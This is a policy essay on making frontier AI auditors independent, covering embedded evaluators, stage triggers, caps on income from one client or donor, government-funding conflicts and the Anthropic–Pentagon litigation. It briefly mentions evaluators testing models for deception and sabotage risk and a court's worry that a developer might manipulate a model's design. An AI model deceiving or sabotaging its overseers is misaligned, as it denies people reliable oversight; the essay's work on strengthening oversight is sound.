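In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, who would work inside the developer but belong to other organisations. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic will host them whatever its rivals do, but will take the other steps in its plan for slowing frontier AI development only if the whole industry takes them too.

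Embedding evaluators in the developer should help most with access. Outside evaluators have so far had much more limited access. Gomez and colleagues describe how Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received time-limited and rate-limited access to the private reasoning of two OpenAI models. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. An evaluator with an employee's access could check such answers against the records and examine models that the developer uses internally and may never release.

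Control over publication is harder to settle. A developer has good reasons to review a report before it appears, since a detailed account of a weak safeguard would help attackers. But the power to remove dangerous details often lets the developer remove embarrassing conclusions too. If the evaluator needs permission to publish, readers can't tell whether it found no problems or was stopped from reporting them. A workable rule would let the developer redact specified kinds of technical detail but leave the evaluator in control of its conclusions and of a statement about what it wasn't allowed to see. The evaluator could send the full report to a regulator, which could check whether the developer had redacted only what the rule allowed.

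Embedding currently resembles co-sourced internal audit more than separate oversight, because outside specialists work within the company's security perimeter and the company decides whether they may stay. It might make evaluators more dependent, since a team that has spent a year learning one developer's systems has more to lose if the developer ends the arrangement. Embedding would be a valuable complement to an outside audit, but it becomes a substitute if a developer can cite its resident evaluators as a reason not to have one. Legislators could make it a step towards separation by having someone other than the developer choose the evaluators, and by requiring the developer to explain publicly why it ended an evaluator's access.

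### Waiting for the audit market

Auditing has to mature as well as the developer. Schuett found few people with expertise in both AI and internal audit, and no established method for auditing advanced developers. Mandating audits early could produce many poor ones, which developers could then cite as proof of safety.

Illinois set a 2028 start date for audits, so audit firms know when they will have customers and have a reason to hire, but the audits will go ahead even if the methods aren't ready. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO duty would instead start only when the first IVO is licensed. This guards against unqualified assessors but gives developers no reason to want any to qualify. A better rule would start the duty once enough assessors were licensed, or on a fixed date if that came first.

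The scope of audits could also grow in stages. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of governance (such as who may approve a release), audits of the security and monitoring systems around a model, and audits of the model itself. Ordinary auditors can already do most governance work with interviews and documents, and much of the systems work resembles established IT auditing. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires specialists, who are scarce, and the results go out of date quickly as users find new ways around its safeguards.

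A regulator could therefore require governance and systems audits now and add model audits later. It should not rely on the cheapest level of audit for long. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures, but attackers still got in through known flaws that it had not repaired.

Rules for approving assessors can tighten in the same way. If each IVO designation in California lasted only two or three years, the state agency could admit imperfect assessors at first and apply a higher standard at renewal. For example, it might accept limited assurance in the first round and later require assessors to show they could obtain enough technical evidence for a firmer conclusion. A permanent designation would shield the earliest assessors from higher standards as methods improved.

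### Which events should trigger the next stage?

A stage marker is the event that moves a developer from one level of separation to the next. A good marker is visible to outsiders, hard for the developer to postpone, and related to the harm the developer could do. None of the obvious candidates meets all three conditions.

| Marker | How easily outsiders can observe it | How a developer could postpone it | Main weakness |
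|---|---|---|---|
| First deployment | Easily, if the release is public | Use the model internally or call the release a limited test | Misses danger before release |
| Headcount | Roughly, from company statements | Hire contractors or use AI agents | Weakly related to risk |
| Funding round | Usually, from filings or the press | Borrow, or take payment in computing time | Measures investors' hopes as much as capability |
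| Capability level | Poorly, without access to the model | Delay the test or dispute its result | Developer often does the measuring |
| Fixed date | Perfectly | Only by changing the rule | Ignores how fast the developer grows |

Capability is the marker most closely tied to risk. Developers already use it in their safety frameworks, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches, for example, a certain level of skill with biological weapons. But Schuett points out that the people who build a model often also test it, and have reasons to play down worrying results. An outside evaluator would therefore have to test the model's capability before the result could trigger the move to outside evaluation. Embedded evaluators could do this testing, which may be the best argument for having them early.

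Headcount is probably the worst of the five. A developer whose AI agents do most of its programming could become more dangerous while its staff shrank. Funding is better because money buys computing power, and investors usually want to announce a large round. Still, a fixed funding threshold can quickly become outdated. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141bn, more than 20 times the amount that triggered the trust's final step.

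The best approach is to use several markers and act on whichever comes first, as Anthropic did with funding and time. A law could require developers training advanced models to separate oversight within six months of their first public release, of raising a set amount of funding, or of an outside evaluator's finding that a model had reached a named capability level, and no later than five years after the company's founding. A developer might postpone one of these events, but it would struggle to postpone them all and could not change the final deadline. The law should also count separation as complete only when the new overseers are in their posts and have access to what they need to check.

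## How much money from one client or donor is too much?

An auditor can be separate from a developer and still depend on it for most of its income. Regulators of accountants and credit rating agencies limit this dependence with fixed percentages, usually 10% or 15% of a firm's income from one client. American AI laws contain no such percentage so far, and AI auditors would find one harder to meet because they have so few possible clients.

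### Where 10% and 15% come from

The 15% figure is best known from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' international code of ethics. The code's strictest fee rule covers audits of "public interest entities", such as listed companies, banks and insurers. If one of these clients supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion. After five such years in a row, the firm must resign unless there is a compelling public-interest reason for it to stay, a regulator or professional body agrees, and an outside accountant reviews each further audit.

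The code is more lenient about other clients, such as family companies. The threshold for them is 30%, and a firm can exceed it for almost five years before it has to consider an outside review. Even then, the firm does not automatically have to resign.

European Union audit law (Regulation 537/2014) also uses 15% for public interest entities, but its requirements apply only when fees exceed that threshold in three consecutive years. The auditor must then tell the client's audit committee and discuss the threat to its independence with them, and the committee considers whether another firm should review the audit. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for two more years at most. The client's own directors therefore have a good deal of say over whether the auditor is too dependent on the client, so the safeguard depends on those directors being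 independent.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council sets lower limits. A firm may not audit a listed company or other public interest entity if it expects the client's fees to regularly exceed 10% of the firm's income. Between 5% and 10%, the partner in charge must tell the firm's ethics partner and the client's board, and consider safeguards. For other clients, the ban starts at 15%, and the firm needs an outside review from 10%. Because the British test is based on expected fees, it can stop a firm from taking on a client, whereas the international and EU tests apply only after the dependence has built up.

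The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has the bluntest rule, with no warning stage. A credit rating agency may not issue or maintain a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last financial year. In 2008, the year after adopting the rule, the SEC had to grant a temporary exemption to LACE Financial, a small agency with a client above the limit.

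| Rule | Line | Period | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| International code, public interest entities | More than 15% of fees | 2 years in a row | Outside review; resignation after 5 years |
| International code, other clients | More than 30% of fees | 5 years in a row | Outside review |
| EU audit law, public interest entities | More than 15% of fees | 3 years in a row | Talks with audit committee; at most 2 more years |
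| UK, public interest and listed entities | More than 10% of fees | Expected regularly | Firm may not act |
| UK, other clients | More than 15% of fees | Expected regularly | Firm may not act |
| US credit rating agencies | 10% or more of net revenue | Last financial year | No rating for that client |

Similar percentage limits can have very different effects. An auditor earning 16% of its fees from a listed company could keep the client for five years under the international code, but could not take the work at all in Britain. A drafter who borrows "15%" for an AI law therefore has to decide what happens when an auditor exceeds it. The figures are also conventions, because an auditor's incentive to please a client grows steadily with the client's share of its income and does not jump at 15%.

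### How many clients a cap requires

If a cap limits each client to a share *c* of an auditor's income, an auditor charging a client a fee *f* needs a total income of at least *f/c*. For a $1.5m audit, that minimum is $10m under a 15% cap and $15m under a 10% cap.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of clients. If *n* clients all pay the same and the auditor has no other income, each supplies 1/*n* of the total, so *n* must be at least 1/*c*. For a 15% cap, 1/*c* is about 6.67, so the auditor needs at least seven clients. With only six, each would supply about 16.7% and exceed the cap.

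Clients rarely pay equal amounts. If one of *n* clients pays *k* times as much as each of the others, its share is *k*/(*k* + *n* − 1), and the auditor needs at least 1 + *k*(1 − *c*)/*c* clients to keep that share within a cap of *c*. Under the stricter caps, one client paying twice as much as each of the others almost doubles the number of clients required.

| Cap | Income needed for a $1.5m audit | Clients needed if all pay the same | Clients needed if one pays double |
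|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15m | 10 | 19 |
| 15% | $10m | 7 | 13 |
| 30% | $5m | 4 | 6 |

(Under the American rule for rating agencies, ten equal clients would be one too few, because the ban applies at exactly 10%.)

An AI auditor would find these caps harder to meet than an accountant would. Six companies signed the White House accord. If all six hired the same specialist auditor at the same price, and it had no other income, each would provide about 17% of its revenue, which is over a 15% cap. In a footnote, Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher cap than other fields because an auditor has so few potential clients.

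A low cap also limits how many specialist auditors can exist. If 14 developers pay equal fees, a 15% cap allows at most two firms that earn all their income from developer audits, because each needs at least seven clients. With 13 developers, only one such firm could exist, and it would have to audit all 13. A developer unhappy with that auditor would have no alternative, and neither would a regulator who thought its work was poor. Under a 30% cap, 13 developers could support three firms.

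Income from other work relaxes these limits. Under a cap of *c* per client, an auditor with *m* equal developer clients can take up to *m* × *c* of its income from them, provided each of its other sources is also small enough. With two developers and a 15% cap, it can take up to 30% from developers, and at least 70% has to come from other customers, donors or government.

Big accounting firms meet this condition most easily. A firm with $10bn in revenue could charge one developer $50m a year and still get only 0.5% of its revenue from that client. But the twenty people in its AI practice might do little other work, and the partner who leads them might owe most of their pay to that client. The British standard partly deals with this. Where partners don't share profits across the whole firm, it compares the client's fees with the income of the part of the firm that determines the lead partner's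 profit share. An AI rule without a similar provision would favour large firms without making the people who do the audits any less dependent.

Low caps can also prevent thorough audits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole organisation, all of which takes more staff time. If an evaluator has $4m a year from other sources, a 15% cap limits its fee from a single developer to about $700,000, and a 30% cap to about $1.7m. If the more thorough audit costs $1.5m, the evaluator can do it only under the higher cap.

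Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia as ways to combine expertise, and these would also spread the money across evaluators. If three evaluators split the $1.5m audit equally, each would need an income of only $3.3m to stay within 15%. But the subcontractors would depend partly on the lead auditor for work, and the lead auditor on the developer. A drafter would therefore have to trace the money back to the developer when calculating each evaluator's share. The FRONTIER Act already applies the same conflict-of-interest rules to subcontractors as to the IVO that hires them.

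Developers could also change evaluators every few years. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation to reduce familiarity and the risk of capture across repeated engagements. Rotation would give an evaluator less reason to please the client, since the contract would end anyway. In a market of six developers, though, it makes each evaluator's income less steady. A firm that has just lost one of three clients is likely to exceed the cap for the two it has left.

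Finally, a cap on each client doesn't limit an auditor's total income from developers. An auditor with seven equal developer clients meets a 15% cap but gets all its income from the AI industry. It can survive losing any one client, but perhaps not a reputation for toughness, which might put off all seven.

### What the AI laws say instead

The main American laws and bills on AI auditors rely on bans and general standards. Illinois's SB 315, the FRONTIER Act, California's SB 813, Ohio's HB 628 and New York's A. 11636 all address the auditor's financial ties, but none sets a maximum share of income.

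| Text | Status | Rule on financial ties | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | No financial interest either way; no pay tied to results | No figure |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditors | Bill | No financial interest either way; no pay tied to results | No figure |
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | Bill | Independence from the AI industry; reports on funding | No figure; regulator could set one |
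| California SB 813 | Enacted | Financial relationships must not affect judgement; no pay tied to results | No figure; agency could set one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | No interest likely to impair independence | General standard |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Independence from the AI industry; reports on funding | No figure; attorney general could set one |
| New York A. 11636 | Bill | No financial stake either way until 2029, then accreditation; no pay tied to results | No figure; state office could set one |

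McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) reads the Illinois ban as covering any financial interest "other than payment for the service". On that reading, an auditor could get its entire income from the developer it audits but could not own a single share in it. The auditor's report must describe its procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any such conflicts among the staff involved, but the Illinois General Assembly's list of contents does not require it to state how much of the auditor's income comes from the developer.

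Anthropic's proposal has a similar gap. In its July 2026 analysis of SB 813, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the company as wanting evaluators who have no "financial interest in the developer" and whose staff are free of major conflicts. This definition covers an evaluator that owns part of the developer, but it doesn't mention a developer that owns part of the evaluator, which the Illinois act also forbids.

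The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would hold compliance auditors to almost the same rule as Illinois does. For IVOs, it leaves most of the detail to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and on reporting funding sources. Each assessment report would need a signed statement that the IVO had no conflicts under those rules. The bill's section on IVOs doesn't repeat the ban on pay that depends on results, so the ban would apply to them only if the Under Secretary added it.

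To get a licence under the bill, an IVO must be independent from "the artificial intelligence industry", which is a broader test than independence from one client. Applied strictly, it would rule out every IVO, since very large developers have to retain IVOs and will presumably pay them. A workable rule would probably need two limits, one on money from the largest client and one on money from all developers combined. The bill would at least provide evidence by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how independent the IVOs were and what threatened their independence.

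The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* uses the same phrase about industry. It would require applicants to list their sources of funding and licensed IVOs to report any changes each year. Members of the advisory council that can take over licensing would be under tighter and much more definite financial rules than the IVOs. They could not own shares in AI companies, except through mutual or exchange-traded funds, or work for a developer or an IVO for a year after leaving the council.

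Money is a particular concern in the Ohio scheme because verification, though voluntary, is valuable to developers. If a verified model injured someone through a risk the IVO had checked, a court would presume that the developer was not liable, unless the injured person could show serious misconduct or a breach of the IVO's conditions. A developer would therefore gain from finding a lenient IVO. The bill counters this incentive, since an IVO would lose its licence if a model it verified caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. The bill is still in committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page.

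California's SB 813 is already law, but it is voluntary. The state agency that writes the criteria for IVOs must consider existing standards from auditing organisations and align its criteria with them where practicable. This gives the agency a fairly direct way to adopt the accountants' 15% test. According to the text in GovBuddy, IVOs must also report yearly on changes in their funding that bear on their independence. Because these reports cover only changes, the agency would also need to ask for the figure in the application to learn that one client has supplied 60% of an IVO's income from the start.

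A companion law requires AI auditors in California to register from January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the legislature moved away from numerical limits as it revised the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a client only during the audit. For everything else, a general test excludes any interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from these independence rules, presumably because their own profession's rules apply.

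The New York bill, introduced in July 2026, gives a regulator the best opportunity to set a percentage cap and adjust it. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, they could use only verifiers accredited by a state office. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would let the office impose any requirements it thought reasonably necessary for independence, and would require it to review its rules every year in light of changes in the market for verifiers. The office could start with a 30% cap while there were few clients and lower it as the law covered more developers. But the bill's explicit ban on financial stakes applies only before 2029, so the office would need to write that ban into the accreditation rules.

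SecureBio's funding disclosure under AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, shows whether money changed hands, but not how much the evaluator depends on it. A $100,000 payment could be 2% of an evaluator's income or most of it. Disclosing the share of the evaluator's income that came from the developer over the last three years would take one more sentence.

### When the money comes from donors

Many evaluators are non-profits and can avoid developers' money by relying on donations. METR has said on its website that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. A strict calculation of the share of its funding that comes from developers would count the credits at their market price.

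Donations can be concentrated too. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which distributes money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, puts its share at 30% to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding. Failure First, a small research project that scores organisations on their independence, estimates that it funds 40% to 60% of AI safety research outside the developers. Both figures are rough, and they are shares of different totals. The newsletter also describes the same dollar amount in one place as grants for AI safety since 2017 and in another as grants for all causes since 2011, which can't both be right. Still, one funder seems to supply around a third of the field's money or more.

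Coefficient Giving doesn't defend this position. It has published an appeal under the title "AI safety and security need more funders". That is an unusual thing for a dominant funder to want, and it makes deliberate pressure on evaluators seem less likely. It doesn't remove the dependence, because an organisation that this funder turns down may have few other places to go. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of one safety project, Coordinal Research, on what it was like to raise money: "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." (Coefficient Giving had declined the founder's request for $1m, which should make one a little cautious about the account.)

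How much a field relies on one funder doesn't determine how much each organisation in it does. An evaluator could get none of its money from Coefficient Giving, or nearly all of it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit known for its public statement on extinction risk, received almost half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, according to the newsletter. METR's predecessor took about $1.5m from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR has since looked for donors outside the usual network, including the Pew Charitable Trusts.

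Grants also arrive unevenly, which makes a one-year test nearly useless. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, reported revenue of $10m in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9m and drew on its savings. A gift of $15,000 in 2024 would have made up 68% of Redwood's revenue that year, but 0.15% of its revenue over both years. American accounting rules can exaggerate such swings, because charities often record all of a multi-year grant as income in the first year. A cap on donors should therefore use an average over at least three years, and probably five.

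### Donors who own part of a developer

Large grants from a donor who owns shares in a developer are closer to client fees than to ordinary philanthropy, even if the donor's motives are good, because the donor gains if the developer's model passes a test. A foundation with no financial stake in any developer may still push an evaluator towards certain research questions, but it gains nothing if a particular model passes.

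*Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Jaan Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, led Anthropic's $124m investment round in 2021 and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on the rating method. Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings, though SaferAI has lowered its score three times, and the newsletter finds SaferAI's criticisms specific and substantial. Anthropic may well deserve first place, but an outsider can't tell from the ranking alone, and the newsletter found no published conflict-of-interest policy that would help.

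The two kinds of donor aren't always easy to separate. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round, and has reportedly since moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle. That removes the personal profit, but if the shares fund future grants, the donor's budget still depends on Anthropic's value. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The newsletter found no evidence that this had influenced any grant. Limits on funding share don't address family ties, so recusal rules have to cover them.

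More donors will probably have stakes in AI developers in future. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a pledge that the newsletter estimated could reach $37.8bn at the company's most recently disclosed valuation. Employees of other developers have become rich too. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, had accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage justified taking the money by saying that such people know where the problems are and want more accountability. This argument is plausible for an institute that works on auditing standards, but it would be much harder to accept for a body that audits the donors' own employer.

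One solution is to treat a donor with a substantial stake in a developer as the developer's affiliate. Suppose an evaluator gets 10% of its income in fees from a developer and 12% in grants from one of the developer's early investors. Each is below a 15% cap, but the combined 22% exceeds it. The rule would need a minimum stake, since almost anyone with a pension owns a little Google stock. An exception like Ohio's for mutual and exchange-traded funds would remove most trivial cases.

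Enforcing it would require knowing who owns shares in each developer. The FRONTIER Act would help with large private developers, which would have to tell the government who owns 5% or more of them, or has done so in the last five years. Listed companies would have to disclose only owners of 50% or more. An early investor with 4% would not be disclosed in either case, and one with 8% would no longer be disclosed once the developer went public. A simpler method is to require evaluators to ask their large donors to declare any shares in the developers being assessed.

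### The American public support test

US tax law already tests for donor concentration. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats a charity as a private foundation unless the charity shows broad financial support or qualifies in some other way, for example as a school or hospital. Most non-profit evaluators would rather avoid private foundation status, because a private foundation pays tax on its investment income and faces strict limits on dealings with insiders, and its donors can usually deduct less.

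Under the main version of the test, at least one-third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public. Government money counts in full, and grants from other publicly supported charities usually do too. Gifts from any other donor count only up to 2% of the charity's total support. The IRS adds together gifts from members of the same family and from companies they control.

A charity that receives $50m of support over five years can count at most $1m from each donor as public support. If one foundation gave $30m, a wealthy individual gave $10m, and many small donors gave $10m between them, the foundation and the individual would count for $1m each and the small donors for the full $10m. Public support would be $12m, or 24%, which is below the one-third threshold. The charity might still qualify under a fallback for charities above 10% if it could show that it was trying to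 attract public support. A new charity has five years before the test applies, and an established one normally loses its status only after failing two years in a row.

The test gives quite different answers from a simple cap on the largest donor.

| Evaluator's donors | Largest donor's share | 30% cap | Public support | One-third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 65%, the rest very small | 65% | Fails | 37% | Passes |
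| Four equal donors | 25% | Passes | 8% | Fails |
| Ten equal donors | 10% | Passes | 20% | Fails |
| Seventeen equal donors | 5.9% | Passes | 34% | Passes |

A charity can pass the IRS test with one donor supplying as much as 68% of its support, if everyone else gives small amounts. An evaluator with ten equal donors fails, although it could lose any one of them and survive. These results make sense for the IRS test, which is meant to show whether a charity has broad public support. For oversight, it matters more whether any one donor could close the evaluator down, and a cap on the largest donor's share is a better test of that.

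The main test also leaves out fees that a charity earns from its charitable work, so a contract with a developer would generally not count. A charity funded almost entirely by such fees can't use this test. An alternative test includes fees, but it counts each payer's fees in a year only up to $5,000 or 1% of the charity's support, whichever is larger. A non-profit funded by six large audit contracts would reach about 6%, far short of a third.

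Some features of the tax test are still worth copying in an AI law. The five-year window would have dealt with Redwood's bad year, the rule on families and their companies makes it harder to split a gift, and the grace period lets a new organisation start with one generous donor. American non-profits already report most of the necessary figures to the IRS each year, so a cap on donors would add little paperwork.

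### Is 30% a defensible line?

Failure First, which describes itself as a single-operator project with no revenue, has proposed a 30% cap for AI evaluators. No legislature has taken up the proposal. The project developed its independence criteria with reference to aviation accident investigation, nuclear regulation, drug trials and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US auditing law passed after Enron.

Those precedents support separation, but none of them limits the share of income that can come from one source, so they don't support the 30% figure. International rules on air accidents require an investigating body independent of the aviation authorities, and international nuclear rules require a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. American rules on drug trials bar members of an ethics board from reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest. Sarbanes-Oxley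 bans auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients, requires lead partners to rotate, and puts the client's audit committee in charge of hiring and paying the auditor.

The closest precedent is the accountants' 30% line for clients that are not public interest entities. It fits AI auditors in one respect, since they tend to have few clients, like the small firms that audit family companies. But it fits badly in another, because accountants accept 30% on the basis that relatively few people get hurt if a family company's accounts are wrong. A frontier developer is much more like a bank, for which the code sets 15%.

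The shortage of clients is a good reason to allow 30% for a while, but it doesn't make 30% safe. For developers' fees, a sensible starting point would be to require an outside review of the auditor's work above 15%, as in the accountants' code, and to ban new work for the client above 30%. The regulator would lower the 30% limit by a set date unless it found that there were still too few developers to audit. Donations from those with large stakes in a developer should count towards the same limits. Donors without large stakes could reasonably supply more than 30% of an evaluator's funding in its first five years, because a new evaluator would otherwise probably take the money from the developers it tests.

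## When does dependence on government become a conflict?

Evaluators that turn down money from developers and their investors often apply to a government instead. Government funding can also create a conflict of interest, even though a ministry has no shares to protect. Governments buy AI models, want their own country's developers to succeed, and use AI in ways that might embarrass them if evaluated honestly. The kind of conflict depends on who relies on the government.

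If an oversight body gets most of its income from the state, its staff come under pressure. They may be willing to criticise a developer but hesitate to test how the army uses the developer's model, or to publish a bad result in the week a minister signs a contract with the company. This would probably affect what they choose to test more than it would lead to false results.

If a developer earns much of its revenue from government contracts, the government may press it for a model with fewer safeguards, and the developer may agree because it can't afford to lose the contracts. An independent auditor might not catch this, because a developer that weakened its own safety framework to keep the customer could still pass a compliance audit like the one in Illinois.

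The hardest case is a state that buys, promotes and oversees AI at the same time. Its officials are then under pressure not to suspend a dangerous model, because doing so might disrupt a system that another department uses every day and hurt a company that ministers have praised as a national success. This conflict can arise without any payment to the officials, so no limit on income can detect it.

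### Should a grant count the same as a contract?

None of the American AI laws and bills compared in the previous section limits the share of an auditor's income that can come from government. The June 2026 U.S. House draft of the Great American AI Act tests whether an IVO is independent of the AI industry, and an IVO funded entirely by Pentagon contracts could presumably still pass. Kalkar and colleagues leave political conflicts to further research, noting that they are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

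Two older rules from outside AI set a percentage threshold for government funding. EU procurement law requires public authorities and some bodies outside government to advertise large contracts and let companies compete for them. Those outside bodies include any that the state finances "for the most part". The University of Cambridge disputed that it was one of them, and in 2000 the European Court of Justice ruled in its case (C-380/98) that the phrase means more than half of a body's total income, which includes its commercial earnings. The body repeats the calculation every year, using the budget figures available when the year starts.

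The judges also had to decide which payments count. They included research grants and the tuition fees that local authorities paid for students, because the state gets nothing specific in return. They left out payments for services, such as commissioned research or consultancy, which they regarded as ordinary trade.

The Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act, an American law, counts both contracts and grants as federal awards. An organisation must report the pay of its five best-paid executives if such awards made up at least 80% of its gross revenue in the previous financial year and came to at least $25m. It is exempt if the public can already find the pay figures in certain official filings.

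The table applies the two tests to four imaginary evaluators.

| Yearly income | Government grants | Government contracts | EU test: grants above 50% | US test: at least 80% and $25m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | $22m | $11m | Met (55%) | Met (82.5%, $33m) |
| $40m | $11m | $22m | Not met (27.5%) | Met (82.5%, $33m) |
| $40m | $22m | None | Met (55%) | Not met (55%, $22m) |
| $10m | $9m | None | Met (90%) | Not met (90%, $9m) |

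The evaluators in the top two rows both get $33m from government, and differ only in whether the money is called a grant or a contract. An agency that wants to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen can often either buy a test under a contract or fund research on the question with a grant. Under the EU approach, an evaluator just over the limit could get below it by persuading the agency to replace a grant with a contract. The distinction also matters in American tax law, where government grants count as public support and so make a charity look less dependent.

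The EU's distinction between grants and contracts suits AI oversight badly. An evaluator with a one-year testing contract has to please the agency again next year, while one with a five-year grant can withstand the agency's displeasure for a while. An AI rule should therefore count grants and contracts together and include a separate test for how soon the government could stop paying.

It should also treat all the agencies of one national government as a single payer, because an evaluator with five federal clients could quickly lose all five to a single order. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within about a week the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and many others had begun to do so. Money from an American state or an allied government would give the evaluator a real second source.

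### What can a government do to a developer that refuses its terms?

Trump's order came out of a contract dispute. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic an agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200m over two years. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

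On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to treat the company as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump issued his order on February 27, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

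A limit on government revenue would have given no warning of this. The agreement was worth at most $100m a year on average. That would be about 20% of revenue for a developer just above the $500m line in Illinois, but Anthropic's revenue was already many times larger. The government's power came mostly from its hold over other companies, such as the cloud providers that run Claude and also sell to the military.

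Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued designations under two different statutes. According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, the California court dealt with one designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth, while the federal appeals court in Washington dealt with the other. In March the California judge blocked the government from enforcing the measures before her. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the Washington court refused to suspend the designation before it while the case proceeded.

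In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising its views on AI, and that the statute gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. It also doubted that the Pentagon feared sabotage. A senior official had emailed Anthropic about a new draft contract the day after Hegseth signed the designation, writing "I think we are very close here."

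The Washington court instead ruled for the government on September 25, by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon may continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. The ruling conflicts less than it seems to with the California court's finding that Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, because a company could still build a restriction into the next model before delivering it.

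On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can refuse to use Claude and can bar its contractors from using it in defence work, but the California ruling against the wider ban still stands.

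The Pentagon's concern about relying on Anthropic is serious, but it is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier. It is a poor reason to stop a housing finance agency from using Claude, or a defence contractor from using it for civilian work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for a think tank founded by former Trump officials, objects that the August decision underrates the uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An army can't easily plan around a system whose maker might object during an operation, and voters elected the president, not Anthropic's directors. The California court agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

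Other developers face the same demand, because Hegseth instructed the Pentagon in January to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. In its request for a rehearing, covered in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing what the Pentagon wants. Refusing would be much harder for a developer with less money for lawyers, a developer that relied on the Pentagon for half its revenue, or a small evaluator with federal contracts.

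Auditors would do little to relieve this pressure. Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude rested on the contract alone, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how Claude was used. The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives excludes risk from the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of "catastrophic risk", and California's SB 53 has a similar exclusion. If the Pentagon persuaded a developer to drop a safeguard for a lawful military purpose, an auditor under those definitions would have no duty to assess the danger.

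### Why the most dangerous industries have public auditors

The best argument for still giving government a large part in oversight is the record of other high-risk industries. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight from the United States and the EU's regime for online platforms. For each, they recorded who developed the audit method, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

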